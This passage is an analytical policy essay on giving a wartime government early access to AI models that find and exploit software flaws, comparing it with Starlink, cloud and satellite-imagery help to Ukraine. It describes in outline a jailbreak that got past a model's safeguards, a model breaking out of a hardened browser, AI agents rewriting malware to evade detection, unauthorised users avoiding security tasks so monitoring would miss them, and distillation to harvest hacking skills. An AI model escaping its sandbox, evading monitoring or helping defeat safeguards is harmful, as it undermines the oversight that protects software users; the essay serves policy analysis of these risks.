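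By autumn, Mythos Preview no longer had the best results on ExploitBench. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, released in September, averaged 11.80 stages, or 12.61 with prompting, and produced a full exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic ran these tests without safeguards, which it says reflects the access approved security users get.

In Anthropic's test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 was no better than its predecessor at finding flaws. It found a flaw in 78.7 percent of trials, compared with 80.0 percent for Mythos 5 and 79.4 percent for Opus 5. But it took control of the program in 17 cases, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. The test covers only certain kinds of flaw, so it doesn't show that models have stopped getting better at finding them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's November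 model finds more. Still, much of the recent progress has been in taking control of programs, the part of the work that helps attackers most.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench. *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the model's training data might have included some of the answers, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. OpenAI obtained these results with Daybreak Blue access, the tier for everyday defensive work.

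Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges, each with a goal to achieve against current software or hardware that had no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI reportedly offered Ukraine, solved 34. Neither solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But OpenAI says Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI's result also came from an expert-led assessment, which is closer than an automated test to how a government team would use the model.

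### Defensive and offensive use so far

The best evidence of defensive use comes from Mosk, who compared 13 organisations in Glasswing with Chinese technology firms, which could not get Mythos. After the launch, the Glasswing group more than doubled its disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese firms. The share of its flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, mainly because attackers were already exploiting fewer of them at the time of disclosure. The defenders seem to have been finding flaws before attackers did.

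Mosk cannot see whether users installed the patches. His data also contain only disclosed flaws, so they would not include a flaw that an organisation found with Mythos and kept for an attack. Offensive use of these models, unlike defensive use, leaves a public record only if somebody catches it or reveals it.

In June a US official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American government systems during a test, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim at a hearing, saying the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Finding vulnerabilities is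 not the same as breaking in, so the official's account is safer to rely on. Even on that account, a test meant to protect the systems produced information that a foreign intelligence service would badly want.

The NSA both protects American systems and attacks foreign ones. The Financial Times reported in June that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to help the agency use its Mythos model. Сизов (2026) summarises the report in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* and notes that it is unclear whether Mythos or the engineers play any part in hacking operations.

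Cyber Command is more open about its general aims. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, is responsible for bringing AI into offensive and defensive operations. He told Axios that the command wanted the strongest models available, whoever made them. He ruled out letting a model attack without human oversight. He did not say that the command was using Mythos.

The best-documented attacks came from Russia's side of the war in Ukraine. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-linked espionage group that used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the US government has tied Midnight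 Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The group used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. This weakens one of the protective services of 2022, because a signature like the one Microsoft wrote for the Foxblade wiper is much less useful if the attacker can change the program automatically as soon as the signature appears. Anthropic says attackers could now outpace defenders in this way, "at least in theory".

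This campaign is weaker evidence about early access, though. The group used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos. It mostly got in by tricking people into approving a sign-in, although it also found flaws in some camera-streaming services. In the whole report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, the only misuse of its strongest models that Anthropic found was one case of illicit distillation. The report is good evidence that AI can do a lot of an attacker's work, but it provides little evidence about what approved users do with Mythos.

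Another case in the same report more closely resembles the ministry's team. CyberScoop describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran an "automated exploit foundry", also without early access.

### How much of an attacker's work a tool does

Supporters of the comparison with 2022 can reply that most defensive tools are dual use, and they are partly right. A government can launch attacks from a rented cloud server, and Ukrainian forces have used Starlink in attacks. Even antivirus software, which cannot break into anything, helped the Russian-linked group check whether its malware would be detected. A rule against every tool that could be used in an attack would have excluded nearly all the help given in 2022.

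But these tools differ in how much of the attacker's work they do. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that a shortage of skilled people, not of vulnerable targets, has limited attacks. Earlier research they cite found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average, which would help explain why attackers have exploited so few of the vulnerabilities discovered. If Murphy and Stone are right, a tool helps attackers most when it does work that otherwise takes a skilled person.

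| Tool | What it gives an attacker | What the attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic filter | Nothing to use against another network | Everything |
| Rented cloud server | A computer to attack from | Find a flaw, write an exploit, break in |
| Scan for missing patches | A list of machines with known flaws | Get or write an exploit, break in |
| Mythos or GPT-6 Astra | New flaws, often with exploits, and help with later steps | Choose a target, reach it, avoid its defenders |

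The reply is more convincing for fuzzers, which are not in the table. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge amounts of odd input to other software and records which inputs crash it. Google runs one continuously on open-source projects. Fuzzers find flaws that attackers can use, but hardly anyone thinks Google should stop. If an AI model were only a better fuzzer, it would be hard to object to early access on the ground that it is dual use.

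A fuzzer can produce crashes but cannot turn them into working exploits. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can do so, starting from crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at a similar task, and Anthropic wrote in March that it was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". In September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. The test leaves out the browser's outer layer of protection, so these exploits would not take over a whole computer. Even so, models went from almost always failing at this step to almost always completing it within about six months, so the comparison with fuzzers is no longer fair, as it was in March.

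The models don't carry out every part of an attack. Someone still has to choose the target and find a way to reach it. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 percent of the time, hardly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about exploits and too little about how AI speeds up the rest of an attack.

A government that already employs good hackers gains less from a model than a beginner does. But good hackers are scarce even in governments, and a model that saved each of them three weeks per exploit would let them attack far more targets. The Russian-linked group appears to have been skilled already, and AI still made it faster.

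A developer could also offer a model that finds flaws but is poor at exploiting them. The two abilities are separable to some extent. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had improved at finding vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Giving the ministry's team Opus 5 would be more like giving it a very good fuzzer, and would help the hospitals nearly as much as giving it Mythos 5. But the team could still give a flaw that Opus 5 had found to a human expert, or to another company's model, to write the exploit.

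## Limiting and withdrawing help after it has been given

If a developer learns that the ministry's team has passed an exploit to the army, it can close the team's account. That stops the team from using the model, but the army still has the exploit.

Withdrawing help can stop future use, recover what the recipient has already gained, or restore the earlier balance between the recipient and its opponents. With a protective service, stopping future use achieves nearly all of this. If Google stops filtering traffic for a news site in Kharkiv, it has nothing to recover because the owner has no copy of the filter, and the site is again as easy to flood with traffic as before. Withdrawal harms the client and may leave it worse off than before it received help. For example, a bank that gave up its own servers when it moved to Amazon's cloud would have nowhere to run its applications if Amazon ended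 the service.

Ending AI access does much less to limit a client than ending a protective service, which leaves the client exposed. The team's reports and exploits are files on the ministry's own computers, and the developer cannot take them back. The enemy's railways remain vulnerable to those exploits until somebody installs the patches.

### Starlink at the front

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was the wartime service most like AI access. SpaceX ran the satellites, but Ukrainians decided how to use the connection, including for attacks. SpaceX tried to limit its use in attacks, and by one account cut off the service during a battle.

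The fullest account comes from Reuters (2025), which interviewed more than three dozen people. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Ten hours later Musk replied that the service was active. SpaceX had been discussing Starlink for Ukraine with the US government since before the war, so the response was less improvised than it looked. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. Poland had bought roughly half of them and was paying the subscriptions.

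Some uses of Starlink in Ukraine were close to a protective service. Officials used it to reach the state records that Ukraine had moved to the cloud, and a former ambassador said it had preserved "the whole state". But soldiers also used Starlink to talk to their commanders, drone crews used it to find and attack Russian targets, and artillery units used it to aim.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, objected to Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. She said that the company had agreed to provide Starlink for humanitarian purposes, such as connecting hospitals, banks and families, and that military communication was acceptable but controlling drones went beyond the agreement. *SpaceX curbed Ukraine's use of Starlink internet for drones* (Roulette, 2023) reports that the company had already taken steps, which she declined to describe, to limit this use. When a reporter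 asked whether SpaceX had foreseen offensive use when it shipped the terminals, she answered, "We didn't think about it." Breaking Defense (2023) quotes her as saying that the Ukrainians were trying to fight for their country, "so I understand it".

Shotwell's distinction is hard to enforce. A message telling a gun crew where its last shell landed is both military communication and part of an attack. SpaceX can restrict the service in particular areas (geofencing) and on fast-moving terminals. Neither restriction lets it separate a call for an ambulance from a call for artillery fire if both come from the same trench. It is also unclear how long the limits lasted. By 2025 some Ukrainian bomber drones and sea drones carried Starlink antennas, and Reuters could not establish whether this went against SpaceX's wishes.

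An AI developer that hosts its model can read the requests it receives and refuse some of them, so it can see more than SpaceX could. But it cannot see how a government uses a report on a hospital database after receiving it.

### The reported cut-off near Kherson

In late September 2022 Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, a southern city Russia had captured. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Musk then ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in the area and in other territory Russia had seized. They said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One gave the date as 30 September, and the others remembered it as about then.

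Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav as a result. Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and Kherson. A signals specialist in the region said the outage lasted several hours, while a drone expert said hers lasted several days.

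The three sources believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukraine's advance with nuclear weapons, a fear that some senior US officials shared. Musk has written that SpaceX "would never do such a thing". The company called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. The outage is well supported by accounts from named people who were there, but the evidence that Musk ordered it is weaker because it depends on three unnamed people. When a reporter asked Shotwell in 2023 whether the limits on offensive use had caused the previous autumn's outages, she said she wasn't sure she knew the answer.

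People often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had switched off coverage near Crimea to stop an attack on Russian ships, but later conceded that his account was flawed. Musk said that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it. According to Snopes (2023), he also said that US sanctions prevented SpaceX from offering the service in Crimea without government approval. If Musk's account is right, SpaceX declined to extend coverage, which is a milder step than withdrawing it from troops already relying on it.

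A Starlink terminal is useless without a signal, so cutting off the service stops all future use. Soldiers keep what they learnt through the connection, such as the position of a Russian gun, but that information is worth little once the gun moves. In these respects Starlink is more like the traffic filter than like Mythos, and the client bears most of the harm from withdrawal. Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off. He had reason to exaggerate, but four months later a software fault took the service down worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed along the whole front.

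Starlink service in Ukraine could also have ended for lack of money. In October 2022 Musk wrote that SpaceX could not fund it indefinitely, but the next day he said the company would keep paying. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for the service.

### Russian terminals and registration

SpaceX did not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops still got it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports from 2024 that terminals were reaching occupied Ukraine through third countries, registered to front men. Soldiers used the terminals to access the internet and relay video from drones. At the end of 2025, Russia began attaching them to drones that could strike targets up to 80 kilometres behind the front.

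SpaceX could not solve this by switching off Starlink in the areas where Russians were using it, because Ukrainians were using it there too. It needed to know which terminals belonged to which side. In early 2026 Ukraine's government therefore introduced a whitelist, under which only registered terminals work in the country. *Countering russian drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, sets out the procedure. Businesses applied through the Diia website from 3 February. Civilians had to take an identity document to a public service centre, and those with more than one terminal had to bring them all. The military had its own system. As a further precaution, registered terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly.

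The block seems to have hurt Russian forces. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that Russian units had "lost all control" and that assaults had stopped in many directions. He also said, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked*, that Ukrainian units had trouble only where they had not registered their terminals in time. As an adviser to the Ukrainian government, he may overstate the effect on Russia and understate the trouble for Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that officials updated the list only once a day, so a unit that registered late would have had to wait.

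The whitelist came roughly two years after the first reports of Russian use. A supplier that wants to cut off only some users needs a reliable way to tell them apart, preferably before the emergency, and Anthropic did not have one in June 2026.

### Traffic maps and satellite images

Sometimes a supplier can remove a dangerous function and leave the rest of a service running. Hours before Russia invaded Ukraine, an American researcher noticed a "traffic jam" on Google Maps that turned out to be Russian troops moving towards the border. The same function could have shown an attacker where civilians were gathering or fleeing. On 27 February 2022 Google confirmed that it had disabled the live traffic layer for Ukraine and information on how busy shops and restaurants were. *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (Culliford, 2022) reports that the company consulted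 regional authorities first, and that drivers using turn-by-turn directions still got live traffic information.

This worked well because drivers could do without the map layer. It is harder with a model that finds flaws, because defenders and attackers need the same function.

The suspension of satellite imagery in March 2025 was harsher, and Ukraine had done nothing to the supplier to cause it. The US government buys images from commercial satellite companies and shares them with allies. On 7 March, AFP's *US halts commercial satellite imagery access for Kyiv* (2025) quoted a government agency as saying it had "temporarily suspended" Ukraine's access. The Trump administration had also stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine that week. *Maxar restores Ukrainian users' access to GEGD satellite images*, a notice from Ukraine's space centre, says Ukraine had used the images to target strategic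 sites in Russia and positions near the front. By 12 March users were reporting that their access was back, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Maxar reportedly restores Ukraine's access to high-resolution satellite imagery*.

Maxar, one of the companies that supplied the images, said it had not changed its service to other customers. It has contracts with dozens of allied and partner governments, and Arab News quotes its statement that each customer decides how to use and share the data. Another government could therefore have passed images to Kyiv, which would have made the cut-off less effective. An AI developer faces a similar problem if its former client can get a comparable model elsewhere.

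The images also resemble an AI model's findings in that Ukraine kept any it had already downloaded. Some would have lost their value quickly. A picture of a missile launcher is of little use after the launcher has driven away, but a picture of an oil refinery can be useful for years. A software flaw is more like the refinery because it remains until somebody repairs the software, and many people may not know that they need to.

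### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a government order barring all foreign nationals from both versions. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

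Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Outlook Business reported that Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply.

The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) describes a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse powerful models.

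Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic wanted its products back on sale, so it had a reason to play down the problem. But if its tests were accurate, the order did little to stop attackers from doing what the Amazon report described, because they could use other models. That reasoning doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself said was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

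Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for more than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

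Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) that the organisations cleared on 26 June included major companies and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them "certain trusted partners" in his letter. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Foreign defenders therefore had to wait longer than the American organisations on the list.

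For Fable 5, Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, and said that it stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Like SpaceX when it limited drone use, Anthropic could narrow the use of a service that was already running, but doing so also hindered some legitimate users. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result "a fragile truce".

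The effects reached beyond Anthropic. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, and that OpenAI did so. OpenAI reportedly offered a model from that family to Ukraine three months later. A government that depends on such an offer therefore has to consider the U.S. government's decisions as well as the company's.

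The order shows how completely a developer can stop future use of a hosted model, but it did not recover earlier findings. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview since April, and neither of Anthropic's two statements about the order mentions any duty to return or delete what they had found.

### Who kept Mythos Preview

Some partners kept the older model, Mythos Preview. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said access to all its other models would continue. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview. Several others told Bloomberg the same but did not confirm it publicly, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

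ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its place, but accounts differ on whether it ever had access to the model. Heise lists it among the participants that lost access, whereas The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic invited the agency to join and then told it that it would no longer get access.

At least two American companies kept Mythos Preview, while ENISA, a European agency, was shut out. The Next Web concludes that nationality decided who kept access. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only three of roughly 200 organisations, and Anthropic declined to explain how it was deciding. It is not publicly known whether the other foreign partners kept the model.

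Those that did keep it were only partly cut off, because they went back to a model that had been the strongest available two months earlier.

### What a cut-off user can still exploit

A simple sum shows how much a former user keeps. Take the flaws it has found, subtract those that its target has patched, and what remains is what it can still exploit:

**flaws left = flaws found − flaws patched and installed**

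The numbers in this example are invented. The ministry's team finds 10 flaws a day in software that both its hospitals and the enemy's railways use, and reports every flaw to the software's maintainers. After 20 days the team has found 200 flaws, and the developer closes the team's account. Within 30 days of the closure, the railways have installed patches for 20 percent of the flaws, so the team can still exploit 200 − 40 = 160. Within 90 days they have installed patches for 60 percent, which leaves 200 − 120 = 80.

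The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Invented case | Found | Patched by day 30 | Left on day 30 | Patched by day 90 | Left on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reports everything | 200 | 40 | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| Team keeps 50 flaws secret | 200 | 30 | 170 | 90 | 110 |
| Developer ends access after 10 days | 100 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Railways install patches faster | 200 | 120 | 80 | 180 | 20 |

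In the last case, the railways patch 60 percent by day 30 and 90 percent by day 90. On day 30, this patching rate helps them exactly as much as halving the team's time with the model, and by day 90 it helps them more. Withdrawing access only limits how many flaws the team finds, and the danger from flaws already found falls only as fast as people install patches.

Keeping flaws secret makes little difference at first but more later. On day 30, the secret flaws add only 10 to the total. By day 90, they make up 50 of the 110 remaining flaws, and they will still be there when the railways have patched all the others, unless somebody else finds them.

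The calculation counts all flaws equally, which exaggerates the danger. Many flaws are useless to an attacker or are in machines the attacker cannot reach. If only one in ten were usable in an attack, the first case would leave 16 usable flaws on day 30 and 8 on day 90. That would still be serious, since one usable flaw can be enough to get in. The calculation also leaves out any flaws the team finds after day 0 with another company's model.

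Real patching may well be slow. Anthropic wrote in October that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever, and contrasted this with the work that follows, starting with verification. The model can help with that work too, so cutting off the team also slows its defence. If the hospitals patch no faster than the railways, they also have 160 open flaws on day 30. The team at least knows where the flaws are and can try to shield those machines in other ways.

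A developer that wants to do more than close the account could report the flaws itself. If its records of the team's sessions show the 50 secret flaws, it can tell the maintainers, and the railways will eventually patch them like ordinary flaws. This is the closest the developer can come to taking back the findings. But it would be disclosing what a client had found in confidence, and in wartime it would be helping the client's enemy protect itself. It would also need records that go back far enough. In June, Anthropic kept data from Fable 5 users for 30 days.

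Withdrawal may be more useful as a threat. A ministry that wants to keep its access has a reason not to pass exploits to the army. But the threat works only if the developer can detect the misuse, and one government office can pass a report to another without leaving any trace in the developer's records. The ministry must also believe that it will keep its access if it behaves well. The June order made this harder to believe, because Mythos 5 users lost access after a problem with Fable 5's safeguards, not because of anything they had done. A user that expects to be cut off suddenly for reasons beyond its control has an incentive to run the model as much as possible before then and save what it finds.

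### Ukraine's preference for models it can run itself

A week after access returned, Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, explained the country's preference for self-hosting to Marchandon and Lo Nostro. He said the June order confirmed that control over one's own AI was "a necessity". The policy covers tools for government services, businesses and the military.

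Kyslyi said it did not matter which country a model came from, as long as Ukraine could run it on its own servers. He called the model "essentially a commodity". Before choosing Google's Gemma to build its own model on, the ministry compared it with models from the French company Mistral and with OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS. Kyslyi said Gemma and Mistral's models matched hosted-only models on many performance tests. He did not say that those tests included finding or exploiting software flaws, where the gap between models can be very large.

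Ukraine has good reasons to prefer self-hosting. It lost access to American satellite images for several days during the war, and Reuters reported that its soldiers lost Starlink during an advance. A promise from an AI company would not fully protect it, because no contract with Anthropic could have kept Mythos 5 running for a foreign client after 12 June. Self-hosting also addresses a concern about personal data. Ukraine removes such data from questions to the Diia assistant before sending them to Google's Gemini because, as Kyslyi put it, they "don't control those models".

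But a developer has equally good reasons to refuse. If Anthropic gave Ukraine a copy of Mythos to run on Ukrainian servers, Anthropic could no longer see misuse, add a classifier or close an account, and anyone who stole the copy would have the model too. The supplier wants to be able to withdraw its help, which conflicts with the recipient's wish for help that nobody can withdraw. This conflict was smaller for the protective services of 2022, because SpaceX was unusual in having to worry about what its client would do with the service. Ukraine also depended on Amazon and Microsoft, but neither needed a way to stop a ministry from using its stored land records as a weapon.

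The conflict is milder for finding software flaws than for most other uses of AI. If Google withdrew Gemini, the assistant in Diia would stop answering until the ministry replaced the model. If OpenAI withdrew Daybreak, the hospitals would keep every patch they had installed, and the security team would keep its list of flaws still to fix. Ukraine could therefore accept hosted access for this purpose without depending on it heavily, and OpenAI could keep its power to end that access. But OpenAI could not take back the findings, which should worry anyone else who runs the same software.

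## How the capability and its findings can be copied

Even if the ministry's team follows every rule, its exploits could reach a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service if someone else copies them. The capability and its findings can spread in four ways: someone can copy the findings, use an approved person's login, train another model on the outputs, or steal the model's weights.

| What spreads | Who could copy it | Would the developer notice? | Could the developer take it back? |
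|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Anyone who can read the team's files | Probably not until someone uses or publishes them | No, though each installed patch makes them less useful |
| Login | Anyone who gets hold of an approved account | Only if the use looks unusual | Yes, but not the findings made with it |
| Abilities | A rival AI company that can collect a great many outputs | Often, because of the volume, but usually late | No |
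| Weights | An insider or intruder where the model runs | Perhaps the theft, but not the later use | No |

A thief would have gained much less from the traffic filters of 2022. Someone who stole a Ukrainian news site's login for its DDoS protection could have hurt the site by switching the protection off. But the login would not have helped them break into a bank or a railway, and it would have stopped working once the owner changed the password.

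Cloud hosting was riskier because a thief with a ministry's login could have copied the land register, and nobody could have taken that copy back. That leak would have hurt mainly the Ukrainians listed in the register, whereas a leaked exploit for a common database program can hurt anyone who runs the program.

### Findings, and Microsoft's early warnings

Findings are the easiest to copy because a report on a flaw may be only a few pages long. Mosk cites Anthropic's statement that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. An attacker who obtained part of that list would not need the model.

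Microsoft has shared such information since 2008 through its Active Protections Program, which gives security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products shortly before the patches come out. Microsoft releases most patches on one Tuesday a month, and attackers then study them to find the flaws they fix. Before the programme, antivirus companies had to race the attackers to do the same analysis. With advance details, they can have a signature ready on the day of the release, which protects customers who need time to test a patch before installing it.

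More than 100 companies take part, according to Microsoft. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, show that they can keep the data safe, and refrain from making attack tools. Under its current terms, Microsoft gives them the details six hours, 24 hours or five days before the patches, depending on how much it trusts them. Some also get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by triggering it. Satter explains in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that such code helps defenders act quickly, but hackers can adapt it for attacks.

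The one confirmed leak came in March 2012, when proof-of-concept code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared on the web soon after the patch. Writing for Microsoft, Wee (2012) said in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code seemed to match what the company had told its partners. The researcher who discovered the flaw recognised his own code in it, and it also contained markers from Microsoft's security team. Microsoft traced the leak to Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, a Chinese security company, which it expelled from the partner programme. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations* reports that DPtech's reasons remained unknown.

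The leak did limited damage because the patch was already out and the code could crash a computer but not take control of it. Microsoft could expel the company, but it could not remove the code from the web.

Later suspicions were more serious. In 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking information about its Exchange mail servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Claims Journal (2025) lists the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons among the victims. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement.

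Microsoft told its partners about the SharePoint flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts thought a leak from a partner was the most likely explanation. The dates are consistent with a leak, but also with hackers finding the flaws themselves. Microsoft investigated but published no finding, and said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

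One confirmed leak in 17 years is a good record for a programme with so many members. But the 2012 leak was discovered because someone posted the code publicly online. A partner that quietly passed the same code to an intelligence service might never have been caught.

Microsoft changed the terms in July 2025 without waiting for proof. A 2021 Chinese law requires companies and researchers to report any vulnerability they find to a government ministry within 48 hours. Partners in countries with such laws now receive a more general description instead of proof-of-concept code. Microsoft first said they would get this description at the same time as the patches, but its current terms give them six hours' notice.

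The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) quotes Mei Danowski, a researcher on Chinese cybersecurity, who thought it reasonable for Microsoft to admit these companies, since they were long-established and not on a sanctions list. Her view is compatible with the new rule, which depends on what the law requires a company to do, not on whether the company is honest.

The rule is awkward for a state that asks for early access to AI, because Microsoft shares less with companies that must report flaws to their government, and the ministry's team is part of a government. The team would also hold more dangerous material than Microsoft's partners do, because it would have exploits for flaws that perhaps nobody else knows about, while the partners learn about flaws that Microsoft will patch within days.

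### Use by people the developer did not choose

A stolen login is worse than a stolen list of findings because whoever has it can use the model on new software. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group had used the model since the day Anthropic announced it and still had access when the story appeared, about two weeks later.

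The word "leaked" in that headline is too strong, because the group could use the model but had no copy of it. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems.

Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to try out new models, not to do harm. UNN's *Anthropic's potentially "dangerous" AI model Mythos accessed without permission* adds that the group avoided security tasks and stuck to tasks such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. This account comes from someone who knew the group and may make its members look better than they were. If it is true, nobody obtained an exploit through this access.

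The incident is still a bad sign for monitoring. Anthropic's statement referred to a report of unauthorised access, which suggests that the company learnt of the problem from outside. Automatic checks look mainly for harmful requests, and these users made harmless ones. A spy using the ministry's account would blend in differently, by asking the model to find flaws in widely used software, as the ministry's own team does every day.

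David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the Discord group's success. In *The Mythos Paradox*, benvanroo, whose company builds AI for national security work, argues more carefully that foreign spies would find it much easier to target a medium-sized partner than Anthropic itself, so every new partner gives them another way in.

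That is a reason to keep the number of users small, as Anthropic now does by default in its upper tiers, and to ask a ministry at war how well it protects its own accounts. Russian intelligence already attacks Ukrainian government networks, and a login to a model like Mythos would make them more attractive targets.

### Training a rival model on the outputs

AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* notes. Distilling a competitor's model without permission can save a lot of time and money.

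In a September 2026 report, Anthropic attributed campaigns of this kind to seven companies based in China. The largest was Alibaba's, which involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. All the campaigns targeted models that Anthropic sells to the public, and Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

Zhipu (also called Z.ai) targeted hacking skills in particular. Before releasing its model GLM-5.3, it turned public data on vulnerabilities into hacking exercises and collected American models' solutions to them. It first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because the model's filters spoiled the results. This attempt seems to be the only case of misuse that Anthropic found on its strongest models. Zhipu then switched to another American company's top model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. It chose these two models because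 its staff thought their safeguards were weaker.

Filters that stop the public from getting exploits also stop rivals from collecting them as training material. Approved users have looser filters, so their sessions are especially valuable to a company like Zhipu. If the ministry's team kept records of a year's work with Mythos and someone stole them, the thief would have thousands of examples of how a leading model finds and exploits flaws.

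It is unclear how much hacking skill a rival can acquire without such examples. Anthropic says its research shows that copying a model's general reasoning also improves the copy's cybersecurity abilities, even when the outputs contain little about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this has limits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did well on general tests in July but poorly at writing exploits. The site says this is because Anthropic's filters had kept exploits out of the outputs that Moonshot allegedly used.

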